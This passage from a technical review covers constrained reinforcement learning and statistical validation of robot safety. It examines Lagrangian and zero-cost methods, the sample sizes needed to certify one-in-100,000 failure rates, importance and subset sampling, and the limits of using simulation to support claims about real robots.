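Most methods turn the budget back into a penalty, but let the algorithm find the right size. The Lagrangian method trains the policy on the reward r − λc, where the multiplier λ is the current price of harm. After each batch, it compares the measured average cost Ĵ_c with the budget and updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(Ĵ_c − d)).

The step size α controls how fast λ changes. While the policy exceeds its budget, λ rises and unsafe actions are penalized more heavily. Once the policy is back under budget, λ falls and the policy can take more risk for reward. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add this rule to PPO and TRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms that limit how far one update can move the policy.

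Under suitable conditions, the right λ leads to the solution of the original problem, but a training run may end before λ reaches that value. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies the method to a vision-language-action model, a large model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. Its runs include only 20 to 100 policy updates, so the starting value of λ matters a great deal. On one task, the robot finished without a collision in 38% of attempts when λ started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6.

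Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies the cost budget directly at each update instead of slowly adjusting a penalty on cost. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) describes the idealised update. Among policies whose action probabilities are close to the current policy's, CPO picks the one with the highest reward that meets the cost budget. If no nearby policy meets the budget, CPO ignores reward and reduces cost as much as possible until one does. CPO has to estimate reward and cost from episodes of the current policy, and these estimates are reliable only for small changes, so an update that appears to meet the budget may still exceed it.

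Wagner and colleagues also show how CPO can get stuck when the cost budget is zero. If one action in a room completes the task and another causes a collision, an untrained policy will sometimes pick the wrong one, so the fastest way to reduce cost is to stop entering the room. The algorithm then never raises the probability of entering again, although a policy that entered and picked the right action would never collide and would get more reward.

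### What an average implies

Even a policy that meets its budget exactly may have some terrible episodes. An average cost of 25 is compatible with every episode costing 25, or with 99% costing nothing and 1% costing 2,500. Markov's inequality gives the most that anyone can conclude from the average alone. If C is the total cost of an episode and is never negative, then for any threshold a,

P(C ≥ a) ≤ E[C] / a.

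A common benchmark setting limits the average cost per episode to 25. Under that budget, at most 25% of episodes can cost 100 or more, because a larger share would push the average above 25 by itself. Every episode could cost 25 without exceeding the budget. To limit a catastrophe to one in 100,000 episodes this way, the designer would have to give it a cost of 2.5 million and then show that the average is at most 25.

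The inequality can also be used in reverse, to check whether a policy met its budget. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained PPO-Lagrangian on simulated driving with a budget of 25. In the hardest setting, they tested ten trained policies for 50 episodes each. The cost exceeded 25 in 39.2% of episodes and 100 in 31.6%. The average cost over those episodes must therefore have been above 31.6, so the policies exceeded their budget on average.

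### One catastrophe in ten training runs

The algorithm has to estimate the expected cost from the episodes it collects. A typical benchmark run lasts 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. If a catastrophe happens once in 100,000 episodes, the expected number per run is 0.1, and about 90% of runs include none. In those runs the penalty for a catastrophe has no effect, however large it is. A developer would need 10 billion steps to expect 100 examples.

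The situation is worse within each update. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) trained its policies in 500 rounds of 20,000 steps, or about 20 full-length episodes each. Suppose the budget were 0.00001 catastrophes per episode. If a round has no catastrophe, the measured rate is zero and the multiplier falls slightly. If it has one, the measured rate is 0.05, which is 5,000 times the budget, and the multiplier jumps. A policy exactly at its budget would cause such a jump about once in 5,000 rounds, ten times as many rounds as the run had.

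Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) point out in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* that as violations become rare, so does the feedback that would help the policy avoid the remaining ones. A policy with one violation per 1,000 episodes gives the algorithm about ten examples in a run of 10,000.

Training could still produce a policy that fails less than once in 100,000 tries. A robot that learns from thousands of common collisions to keep its distance may also avoid the rare ones, and its true failure rate could then be much lower than the training data can show. Even if all 10,000 episodes came from the final version of the policy and none ended in a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about one in 3,300. In fact the episodes come from hundreds of successive versions, so even that bound does not apply.

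### Harms missing from the cost

The budget limits only what the cost function measures. In the driving simulator that Tetteh and Fleming used, the cost becomes positive when the car hits something, so a near miss adds nothing to it. *SafeDojo* labels each moment as contact or no contact, so a light brush against an obstacle counts the same as a hard blow. The paper lists the missing contact force as a limitation.

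Developers may also replace the cost they care about with one that is easier to optimise. *SafeDojo* predicts the probability of contact at each step and averages the 16 highest values. At the end of training this average was 0.101, under its budget of 0.2. The paper notes that meeting this substitute budget doesn't establish that the robot meets the original constraint in deployment.

A robot can also keep its safety cost low by doing very little. Tetteh and Fleming found that no policy finished even one stage of the route on a simulated racetrack, and that policies with lower safety costs had mostly travelled less far. A low safety cost therefore means little without the task success rate.

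### CORE-RL's test of twelve policies

CORE-RL, published by GS and colleagues in October 2026, is a large-scale example of testing the results of constrained training. It treats each policy as a black box and runs it for 10,000 simulated episodes in every condition. The policies were trained with four algorithms (PPO, TRPO and the Lagrangian version of each) on three tasks. In the Ant task, a legged robot moves forward under a speed limit. In CarGoal and PointGoal, a simple robot drives to a target past hazards. An episode counts as a failure if the robot does not complete the task or its total safety cost exceeds 100.

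| Task | Algorithm | Cost above 100 | Task not completed | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | TRPO | 99.8% | 1.5% | 99.9% |
| Ant | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| CarGoal | TRPO | 19.7% | 0 | 19.7% |
| CarGoal | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3.0% | 1.6% | 4.6% |
| PointGoal | TRPO | 12.3% | 0 | 12.3% |
| PointGoal | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.1% | 0.8% | 2.9% |

The Lagrangian version reduced violations about sixfold on the two driving tasks and eliminated them on Ant. PPO-Lagrangian did less well. It still broke the limit in 80% of Ant episodes. On CarGoal it cut violations from 19.5% to 3.7%, but it failed to complete the task in 10.1% of episodes, while plain PPO always completed it.

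The Ant result is the closest these experiments come to a claim about rare failure. There were no violations in 10,000 episodes, and the paper's Clopper-Pearson bound on the violation rate is 0.0004 at 90% confidence. This is 40 times the limit of one failure in 100,000 tries, but more episodes could tighten it.

However, "no violations" depends on the threshold the testers chose. They trained the policy with a cost budget of 25 but judged it against a threshold of 100. Its average cost was about 30 per episode, so it regularly broke the speed limit and exceeded even its training budget. In an appendix, the upper bound on the same policy's failure rate, averaged over nine settings with small bounded noise, is 3% with a threshold of 100, 38% with 50 and 80% with 25. A threshold of 100 may be reasonable for brief speeding, but not for collisions with people.

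GS and colleagues then added random noise, equal to 10% of each variable's range, to the policy's observations and actions. On PointGoal, TRPO-Lagrangian's overall failure rate rose from 2.9% to 68%. The robot missed its goal in 63% of episodes and exceeded the safety limit in 15%, and in some episodes it did both. Nearly all of the increase came from the observation noise, since noise on the actions alone gave a failure rate of 3.0%.

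Under the same noise, plain TRPO failed in only 38% of episodes because it reached the goal more often, but it exceeded the safety limit in 22%. The constrained policy still exceeded the limit less often than TRPO, but seven times as often as it had without noise. Milder, bounded perturbations of up to 6% did little harm, leaving the constrained policy's overall failure rate on PointGoal at about 3%.

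The paper certifies a policy in a given condition if the upper bound on its failure rate is at most 5%. Near that threshold, a small difference in the number of failures can change the result. TRPO-Lagrangian on CarGoal failed certification without noise, with a bound of 5.10%, but passed with a little noise on its actions, with a bound of 4.93%. It failed in 460 of 10,000 episodes without noise and 444 of 10,000 with it. Chance easily explains that difference, so the results don't show that the noise made the robot safer.

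Each algorithm also had only one training run per task, with a single random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). This matters to anyone choosing an algorithm, but not to an operator judging one delivered policy, because the 10,000 episodes measure that policy. In the experiments by Wagner and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian completed an average of 58% of its episodes on a hopping task without any cost, but the standard deviation across five seeds was 44 percentage points, because some runs were almost always safe and others almost never.

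### Penalties large enough to rule out failure

Defenders of reward penalties can reply that a large enough penalty makes the optimal policy safe. A value function gives a policy's expected total future reward from each state. Control theorists call it a safe value function if the policy that maximises it never fails.

A simple version of the argument shows how large the penalty must be. Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and R, so the discounted total is at most R/(1 − γ). Suppose that at least one policy never fails, and that every other policy fails within T steps with a probability of at least q. A failure penalty P then lowers the expected total of those other policies by at least q·γ^T·P. If

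P > R / ((1 − γ) · γ^T · q),

each of them ends up with a negative total, while the policy that never fails has a total of at least zero. The optimal policy therefore never fails.

With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and T = 500, a penalty of about 15,000 is enough if unsafe policies are certain to fail. If they fail only once in 100,000 episodes, the penalty has to be about 1.5 billion, while the largest possible total discounted reward is 100. The argument also holds only if some policy never fails. When a person can step in front of a robot that has no room to stop, there may be no such policy, and then no penalty can remove the risk.

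The larger difficulty is that the theorem applies to the policy that maximises the objective exactly, whereas training produces only an approximation from a limited number of episodes. A penalty of 1.5 billion has no effect in the 90% of runs without a catastrophe, and in the others a single catastrophe would outweigh all the other data in its batch. Large penalties cause problems even in ordinary conditions because, according to Wagner and colleagues, they tend to produce overly cautious policies that rarely complete the task.

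### Constraints aimed at rare harm

A designer can also use a chance constraint, which limits the probability of harm directly rather than the average cost, such as P(collision) ≤ 0.00001. This is clearer than a budget of 25 cost units and avoids the looseness of Markov's inequality. But estimating the probability of a collision takes just as many episodes, because it is also an average, of a cost that equals 1 in episodes with a collision and 0 in the rest.

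Tail-risk constraints limit the average penalty over the worst episodes, for instance the worst 1%. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which Kushwaha and colleagues list among the risk-sensitive criteria. A catastrophe that has a penalty of 1 and happens once in 100,000 episodes adds 0.00001 to the ordinary average and 0.001 to the average of the worst 1%. The catastrophe therefore has 100 times the weight under the constraint, but 10,000 episodes will still probably not include one.

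These constraints become more useful when the cost is graded, so that near misses also add to it. The worst 1% of 10,000 episodes then gives the policy 100 close calls to learn from before a serious failure. This works only if near misses resemble real accidents and the cost rises before an accident happens. Tetteh and Fleming tried to get such a warning from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, but found no score that rose in the 40 steps before a collision on their racetrack. Training with these scores reduced the share of very high-cost episodes from 31.6% to 19.4% on the hardest driving setting, but raised it from 14.0% to 32.7% on the easiest.

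Zero-cost methods allow no harm, so they set the budget for expected cost at exactly zero. Since costs are never negative, a policy that meets this budget has zero probability of any violation. Lagrangian methods handle a zero budget badly because the measured cost can never fall below it, so the multiplier can only increase. Wagner and colleagues developed SB-TRPO for this setting. At each update, the algorithm calculates the largest cost reduction available close to the current policy, requires 75% of that reduction, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. This avoids the failure in which CPO learns never to enter the room.

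With a finite number of states and exact updates, the cost provably converges to the lowest achievable value, which is zero if any zero-cost policy exists. A real training run is finite and relies on noisy estimates, so its cost may still be well above zero when it ends. The table shows the share of episodes with no cost after 20 million training steps, averaged over five seeds. The reward figures count every unsafe episode as zero.

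| Task | SB-TRPO: safe episodes | SB-TRPO: reward | CPO: safe episodes | CPO: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, speed limit | 100% | 860 | 100% | 880 |
| Car Circle | 99% | 7.5 | 99% | 0.96 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 98% | 48 | 99% | −3.8 |
| Point Push | 79% | 0.33 | 77% | −1.2 |
| Car Push | 71% | 0.38 | 93% | −1.3 |
| Point Goal | 68% | 1.6 | 86% | −1.3 |
| Car Goal | 66% | 1.4 | 82% | −0.73 |

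On the harder tasks, SB-TRPO is unsafe in roughly a fifth to a third of episodes. CPO is often safer there, but its negative rewards suggest it makes little progress. Even the 100% for Hopper is rounded, since the average cost was slightly above zero. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to sparse cost signals and noisy gradient estimates, which affect every method they tested. They recommend adding safeguards when the robot is in use.

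Hao and colleagues use a graded signal instead. Their algorithm trains a network to predict a risk score between 0 and 1 for each state. The score is higher when violations are larger or sooner. For a deterministic policy in a deterministic world, the exact score is zero only if the policy never breaks a constraint from that state onwards. When the changes that would increase reward and reduce risk conflict, the algorithm removes from each the part that works against the other and combines what remains. With exact gradients, smooth objectives and small enough steps, every such update provably increases reward and reduces risk.

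The method broke a constraint in 0.30% of episodes on DoggoGoal and 0.48% on CarGoal, but in 4.91% on PointGoal and 4.49% on RacecarGoal, averaged over five seeds and the last tenth of training. PPO-Lagrangian's rates in the same experiments ranged from 3.3% to 48%. Even the best result, 0.30%, is 300 times the limit of one failure in 100,000. CPO violates its constraint in 47% of CarGoal episodes in one paper and 18% in the other, so the test conditions must differ considerably, and the two papers don't show that this method is far safer than SB-TRPO.

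### Safety training for vision-language-action models

These benchmarks mostly use small networks that receive a few dozen numbers, such as distances to hazards. Robots that follow spoken or written instructions increasingly use vision-language-action models, which have to recognise danger in camera images. SafeVLA (Zhang et al., 2025) trains such a model with PPO-Lagrangian and is the standard comparison in later work.

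Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, argue that SafeVLA penalizes harm too broadly, with a global penalty that makes the robot cautious even where nothing can go wrong. Their method trains a second network, a safety critic, to estimate the worst safety margin the robot will face from its current situation if it acts as safely as possible. Where that margin is positive, the policy trains only on the task reward. Elsewhere, it trains only to increase the margin. A separate vision-language model supplies the margins by rating images on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. The deployed robot runs only the policy.

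Tayal and Nambi tested each method for 200 simulated episodes in five environments. The table gives the average safety cost per episode and, in brackets, the share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal without a violation.

| Environment | No safety training | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car, obstacle course | 45.7 (8%) | 2.66 (22%) | 1.30 (32%) |
| TurtleBot, indoor navigation | 22.2 (30%) | 14.6 (34%) | 6.90 (54%) |
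| Safety-CHORES, navigation | 13.2 (45%) | 1.82 (59%) | 1.44 (68%) |
| Safety-CHORES, fetching | 14.1 (15%) | 8.98 (34%) | 5.50 (49%) |
| Franka arm, reaching | 45.0 (10%) | 13.4 (34%) | 3.50 (45%) |

Both safety methods reduce harm in every environment, and ShieldVLA reduces it more. The paper reports that ShieldVLA's average advantage over SafeVLA is 57%, but the safety costs in its table give 55%. The paper's best policy still fails to finish safely in about a third of episodes. These results are evidence about which training method to prefer, but they don't support a claimed failure rate of one in 100,000.

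Tayal and Nambi also replaced the graded image ratings with a plain signal for collision or no collision. On the TurtleBot task, the average safety cost fell from 6.90 to 2.80, but safe success also fell, from 54% to 31%. On the Franka arm, the cost fell from 3.50 to 1.20 and safe success from 45% to 25%. In these two cases, the graded signal made the robot more useful but also more harmful, which complicates the case for graded costs.

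*SafeDojo* deals with the shortage of accidents by staging them in simulation. A video model generates what the robot's camera would see after each action, so the policy can practise without damaging anything. For each group of tasks, *SafeDojo* trained the video and safety components on 1,500 simulated attempts, half of which included a collision. The safety component can therefore train on hundreds of accidents, however rare they are in normal use, provided that someone knows which accidents to stage.

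With obstacles placed near the target object, as in training, the policy completed 53.25% of attempts without a collision, compared with 45.00% for SafeVLA. When the researchers moved the obstacles to new positions along the robot's path, the two were almost equal, at 49.62% and 49.50%. On real robots, the policy averaged 70% over five tasks, the best result of the methods compared, but the researchers urge caution because there were few trials.

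The safety component can raise false alarms, just as a collision detector can in a failure test. If it wrongly flagged 1% of safe episodes, the false alarms would outnumber real one-in-100,000 events by about 1,000 to one. It could still steer a policy away from common collisions, but it could not show whether rare ones still happen.

ShieldVLA has a related weakness, because its critic needs plenty of experience close to the boundary between safe and unsafe situations. Tayal and Nambi acknowledge that this experience is hard to get where unsafe events are very rare. A robot that already harms someone in only one of 100,000 tasks would have this problem.

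## Using simulation to find and count rare failures

Simulated failures hurt no one, and a computer can run many simulations at once, so simulation can supply the rare failures that training and testing on real robots hardly ever produce. With good sampling methods, tens of thousands of simulated runs can be enough to estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000. But that estimate applies only to the simulator, and showing that the real failure rate is equally low can take as many real trials as testing without simulation.

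### The cost of plain sampling

The simplest method, Monte Carlo sampling, draws situations at random with the frequencies expected in service, runs the policy in each and divides the number of failures by the number of runs. If the true failure probability is p, the standard error after n runs, as a fraction of p, is

√((1 − p) / (np)).

Estimating a failure rate of p = 0.00001 with a standard error of 10% of that rate takes about 10 million runs. These produce about 100 failures, and the estimate falls within 10% of the true rate about two times in three. Getting that close 95% of the time takes 38 million runs. The zero-failure test needs 299,572 because it only sets an upper limit on the rate. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that the number of runs needed grows in proportion to 1/p, so each additional nine of reliability takes ten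 times as many.

Ten million runs can still be practical in simulation. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) reports 30,000 simulated pick-and-place attempts in under 14 hours on one workstation. At that speed, 10 million would take about six months, or two days on 100 workstations. A real robot taking one minute per attempt would need 19 years. However, Kim's controller was a simple script, and a large vision-language-action model that needs realistic camera images takes much more computation per run.

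### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the test than in service, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. Let P(s) be the probability of situation s in service and q(s) its probability in the test. After N runs, the estimated failure rate is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ w(s_i) · f(s_i), where w(s) = P(s) / q(s),

and f(s_i) is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it doesn't. A situation that comes up 50 times too often gets a weight of 1/50, so on average the estimate is correct. The only condition is that q gives some chance to every situation in which the policy can fail.

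In the hospital robot example, the robot has a close encounter on one delivery in 100 and strikes a person in one of every 1,000 encounters. If testers put a close encounter into half of the simulated deliveries, a strike occurs about once in 2,000 runs. Each strike is given a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 to correct for the added encounters, so the estimated strike rate is 0.02/2,000, or one in 100,000, which matches the true rate. About 200,000 runs produce 100 strikes, enough for a 10% standard error. Without the added encounters, that took 10 million runs.

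The saving depends on knowing which deliveries are dangerous. Suppose the testers only thought of people in front of the robot, but it also backs into somebody on one in 100,000 of the other deliveries. These strikes almost double the true rate. The other deliveries are 99% of service but only half of the test, so a strike in one of them has a weight of 1.98, as much as 99 strikes of the expected kind. The test includes about 100,000 of these deliveries, and there is a 37% chance that none of them will produce a strike. The estimate would then be about half the true rate, with no sign of the error in the data.

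Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, limit this problem by drawing a share α of the runs from the suspected danger zone and the rest from the normal mix. No weight can then exceed W_max = 1/(1 − α). They also derive a ceiling on the failure rate that holds with confidence 1 − β for any number of runs:

p ≤ Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7 W_max ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)).

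Z̄ is the weighted average and V is the variance of the weighted outcomes. In a simulation of a small drone that had to stay within a height range, a million runs gave an upper bound of 1.38% on the failure rate, compared with 1.43% for plain sampling. The true rate was about 1.37%.

Those failures were more than 1,000 times as common as five nines allows, and the formula needs many more runs at lower rates. At 95% confidence, its last term alone stays above one in 100,000 until N reaches about 861,000, even if no run fails. Importance sampling can therefore give a good estimate of the failure rate long before N is large enough for this bound to certify it.

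If the simulator draws a new disturbance at every step, a run's weight is the product of the weights at each step, so in long tasks a few runs can dominate the average. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, draw each disturbance from a distribution that depends on the system's current state. On four simulated systems, this gave more accurate estimates than plain sampling or earlier forms of importance sampling.

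### Subset simulation

Testers who don't know which situations are dangerous can approach them in steps. Subset simulation, as *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) explains, breaks a rare event into a chain of nested events that are each fairly common. If F₅ is the failure and F₁ to F₄ are increasingly close calls, then

P(F₅) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · P(F₃ | F₂) · P(F₄ | F₃) · P(F₅ | F₄).

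Five steps with a probability of one in ten multiply to one in 100,000.

For the hospital robot, the measure of danger could be the smallest distance between robot and person during a run. The testers start with 1,000 ordinary runs and find, say, that the closest 100 came within 80 cm. The program then makes small random changes to those 100 situations, such as a different walking speed, until it has 1,000 new runs. It keeps a change only if the robot still comes within 80 cm and the change passes a second rule, which preserves the frequencies of situations expected in service. Perhaps the closest tenth of the new runs came within 50 cm. The next step starts from those. The fifth step ends in contact, after about 5,000 runs in total.

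If all the runs were independent, each step would have a standard error of 9.5% and the product one of 21%. Plain sampling would need 2.2 million runs to match that. The real error is larger because the new runs resemble the ones they came from, but this method still needs far fewer runs than plain sampling.

The method relies on close calls that lead up to the failure. Suppose the policy keeps well away from everyone except people in white coats, whom it mistakes for a wall. The close calls in the first 1,000 runs may all involve other people, and small changes to those runs will never introduce a person in a white coat. The final estimate would then leave out the most important failure.

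### Results in driving and robotics

The best-known claim of a large speed-up comes from driving. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained simulated background cars to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, and weighted the results to match naturalistic driving data. They tested a real automated car in simulated traffic on test tracks, and reported that the evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. A 1,000-fold speed-up would reduce 10 million runs to 10,000.

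*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same approach to a robot, a simulated four-legged Go2 that has to walk across uneven ground. At each step, the simulator can place a bump or hollow in the robot's way, chosen from 10,000 combinations of position, radius and height. A small network scores how risky each combination is. When the highest score is above a threshold, the simulator mostly picks risky combinations, but picks uniformly at random 1% of the time, and records the weight.

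The researchers used the same scores to choose training data for a second policy for difficult terrain. On the robot, a gate switches control to the second policy when the predicted risk is high. The researchers evaluated each version in about 120,000 weighted runs.

| Version | Failures per 10,000 runs | Multiple of the five-nines limit |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 3.58 | 36 |
| Further training on random terrain, best round | 3.57 | 36 |
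| Specialist after six rounds, first gate setting | 2.43 | 24 |
| Same specialist, gate opens at lower risk | 1.47 | 15 |

Training on random terrain achieved almost nothing, which fits the earlier point that rare failures barely appear in ordinary training data. The weighted runs contained many of them. In 119,920 matched runs, the final system succeeded in 681 where the original policy failed, whereas plain sampling would have produced only about 43 failures of the original policy in total. The final system also failed in 335 runs where the original succeeded.

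### Searching for failures and estimating a rate

To fix a policy, a developer needs examples of failure more than a failure rate. In adaptive stress testing, as Kim describes it, a reinforcement learning algorithm controls the disturbances and looks for the most likely sequence that makes the system fail. Other adversarial searches use optimisation to push the system towards a violation. Dietrich and colleagues note that such searches usually cover only part of the situations that lead to failure.

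Kim's own method maps the boundary between success and failure. In the first stage, a scripted controller made 10,000 attempts with a simulated Franka arm while friction, mass, object size and other conditions varied evenly over wide ranges. In the second, it made 10,000 more under conditions where the first stage had shown success rates between 30% and 70%. The controller succeeded in 33.3% of attempts in the first stage and 63.9% in the second. The rate rose because the mix of conditions changed, not because the controller improved. Neither mix reflects how often those conditions occur in a factory.

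The map is still useful. On Kim's fitted boundary, the robot has an even chance of succeeding with a one-kilogram object when the friction coefficient is about 0.82, so an operator could keep heavy, slippery objects away from that robot. But a search could find 10,000 failures in situations that almost never occur, or find none because it missed the situations where the robot fails.

Suppose testers run 50,000 simulations in an adversarial search, drawing a tenth of them from the normal mix of conditions, and find no failures. By the zero-failure formula, those 5,000 runs put the failure rate below about one in 1,700 at 95% confidence. The other 45,000 tighten that limit only if the testers know how likely the search was to reach each kind of failure, and most search algorithms don't provide that probability.

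Searching for failures and estimating their rate work well together when the search comes first. Dietrich and colleagues used a statistical model to find a failure-prone region, sampled it heavily, and then weighted the results to correct for the extra sampling. In the drone experiment the model missed some failures, but these could still turn up in the runs drawn from the normal mix of conditions.

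### Three sources of error in a simulated rate

Every method so far estimates how often the simulated robot fails in the situations the testers chose to simulate. More runs reduce the sampling error but don't correct mistakes in the physics, the assumed frequencies or the definition of failure.

Most published comparisons of simulation with reality test whether a simulator ranks policies correctly. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with a real robot arm, using five vision-language-action models, nine tasks, 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The average rank correlation was 0.40 for the worst simulator and 0.70 for the best, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Lightly fine-tuning the policies on data from the best simulator raised its correlation to 0.875. *SimFoundry* (2026), which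 builds simulated copies of real scenes, reports an average correlation of 0.911 between simulated and real scores.

These are good results for choosing between policies, but a simulator can rank five policies perfectly and still get every failure rate wrong by a factor of ten. The learned simulator in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) tracks real performance closely but gives slightly higher scores than reality. This matters little for ranking policies, but in a safety claim it would make a policy look safer than it is. The comparisons also involve policies that fail often, so they don't test whether the simulator reproduces a failure that happens once in 100,000 tries.

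Kim reports a more drastic mismatch, in which one version of the GR00T N1.6 model succeeded in 97.65% of attempts on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, but in none of 68 industrial scenarios in another simulator. Kim attributes the drop to the change of simulator. The scenarios also differed, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from differences in physics and graphics.

The estimated failure rate depends directly on the assumed frequencies, which *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) calls the "operational likelihood model", as with the hospital robot that moved to a busier ward. Small errors also compound over long tasks. If a failure requires a dangerous disturbance at each of 30 steps, underestimating each probability by 5% makes the failure look about 4.7 times rarer than it is. Testers can recalculate the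 weights for new frequencies without repeating the runs.

Car developers can take these frequencies from large records of ordinary driving, but few robot developers have comparable records for hospitals or homes. He et al. treat all 10,000 terrain combinations as equally likely. That is fine for comparing two policies, but it means that 1.47 failures in 10,000 runs is the rate for a mix of terrain that exists only in the simulator.

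The difficulty disappears when the only randomness is inside the policy, because a computer can calculate the exact probability of each random choice. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities of more than 300 events that arise from an AI agent's random choices, some as rare as one in a billion. For a robot, this method would cover randomness in the policy's actions but not in how people around the robot behave.

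The third source of error is the rule that labels a run a failure. In the Go2 experiments, a run fails if the robot's body drops below 15 cm or tilts by more than 1.3 radians, or if its body or thigh hits something with a force above 80 newtons. It also fails if the robot gets stuck or doesn't reach the end in time. The published rate therefore includes late arrivals as well as falls. To estimate the rate of falls alone, an operator would have to apply a narrower rule to the same runs. Accounting for harm to bystanders would require adding them to the simulation.

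### From simulated runs to a claim about the real robot

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) sets out the conditions under which simulated runs support a formal bound. It treats the simulator as a random number generator that outputs success or failure. If k of n runs fail, the upper limit on the failure rate is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, the same one used for physical trials. This bound holds however complicated the robot or the policy is.

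The bound holds only if the runs are independent and the simulator exactly reproduces the randomness the robot will meet. Vincent and colleagues say these assumptions never hold exactly in practice. They also warn against testing several policies and reporting the bound for the best one, because each extra policy makes a lucky result more likely. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted chance that the bound is wrong by the number of policies tested. With 20 policies, a zero-failure test for a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 then takes about 599,000 runs per policy.

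Vincent and colleagues extend the bound to allow for a stated amount of difference between simulation and reality. If the real failure rate is at most η higher than the simulated one, then the upper bound on the real rate is the simulated bound plus η. For five nines, η has to be below 0.00001, and somebody has to justify that figure. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, point out that the bound is valid only if the assumed gap is correct, and that a cautious assumption directly loosens it. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (November 2026) derives a related trade-off for policies trained in simulation, where a larger gap may mean that its safety test needs more data before it can certify a policy.

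### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

Later methods measure the gap instead of assuming it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run the same situations in reality and in simulation, and use the differences to correct a larger set of simulated runs. With n pairs and N further simulated runs, the estimate is

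(1/N) Σ sim_j + (1/n) Σ (real_i − sim_i).

If the policy succeeds in 90% of simulated trials, but in paired trials the real robot's success rate is five percentage points lower than its simulated copy's, the corrected estimate is 85%. The correction removes the simulator's bias on average, and its uncertainty depends on how much the difference between real and simulated results varies from pair to pair.

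Badithela and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. With 60 pairs and 700 further simulations, the 90% confidence interval for the average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.160, and the method needed about a quarter fewer real trials. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. In another experiment the correlation was close to zero, and simulation did not help. Extra simulation also cannot make up for a shortage of pairs. Even with 50,000 simulated runs, the interval stayed wider than the limit set by the 60 real runs.

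Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give a formula for the best possible saving with a similar method. With n pairs, k further simulated runs and a correlation ρ between real and simulated results, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) · (1 − ρ² · k/(k + n)) · Var(real).

With unlimited simulation, the number of real trials needed falls to 1 − ρ² of the original, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results. A correlation of 0.72 cuts the number of real trials by about half, and 0.9 cuts it by 81%. High correlations are much harder to reach for rare failures, because the simulated robot has to fail in the same trials as the real one. If both fail once in 100,000 trials and half of those failures coincide, ρ is about 0.5 and the number of real trials falls by 25%. Luo and colleagues say in a footnote that measuring rare extremes is critical for validation but not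 the focus of their work.

With a safe robot, the usual outcome is that none of the real trials fails, and then the correction contains almost no information about the failure rate. A real failure either coincides with a simulated failure or it doesn't, so

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(real failure without a simulated one).

Simulation can estimate the first term on the right to any precision. The second term is the rate of real failures that the simulator misses, and only real trials can bound it. After 1,000 pairs without such a miss, its 95% upper bound is still 0.3%, or 300 times the five-nines limit. Even a simulated failure rate of one in a billion would leave the bound on the total at 0.3%. Lowering the second term's bound to one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 real trials without a miss, as many as testing without a simulator would require.

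Chen and Weng's method avoids pairing. A gambler bets against each possible value of the robot's true average, using a bank of simulators to decide how much to stake. If the gambler's wealth against some value grows 20-fold, the method rejects that value at 95% confidence. Only real outcomes settle the bets, so the guarantee holds even if every simulator is wrong. Inaccurate simulators only make the wealth grow more slowly. In tests that included a humanoid, a four-legged robot and a mobile arm, the confidence intervals were about 52% narrower than those of earlier methods.

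The rules of the bet also limit how much simulation can help support a claim of five nines. In a bet against a failure rate of μ, one successful trial can multiply the gambler's wealth by at most 1/(1 − μ), because a larger stake could leave the gambler in debt after a failure. For μ = 0.00001, even a gambler whose simulators correctly predict that the robot will never fail needs 299,572 successes in a row to reach a wealth of 20, the same number that the zero-failure test requires.

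### Weighting the real trials

Testers can do better by using importance sampling on the real robot. In a study by He and colleagues, a robot arm placed a banana on a plate in 50 test scenes, chosen partly by predicted risk, and the outcomes were weighted to correct for that choice. The estimated failure rate fell from 11.15% for the original policy to 3.72% for the combined system (95% interval 1.3% to 6.6%). The weights were so uneven that, by a standard measure, the 50 trials gave about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones.

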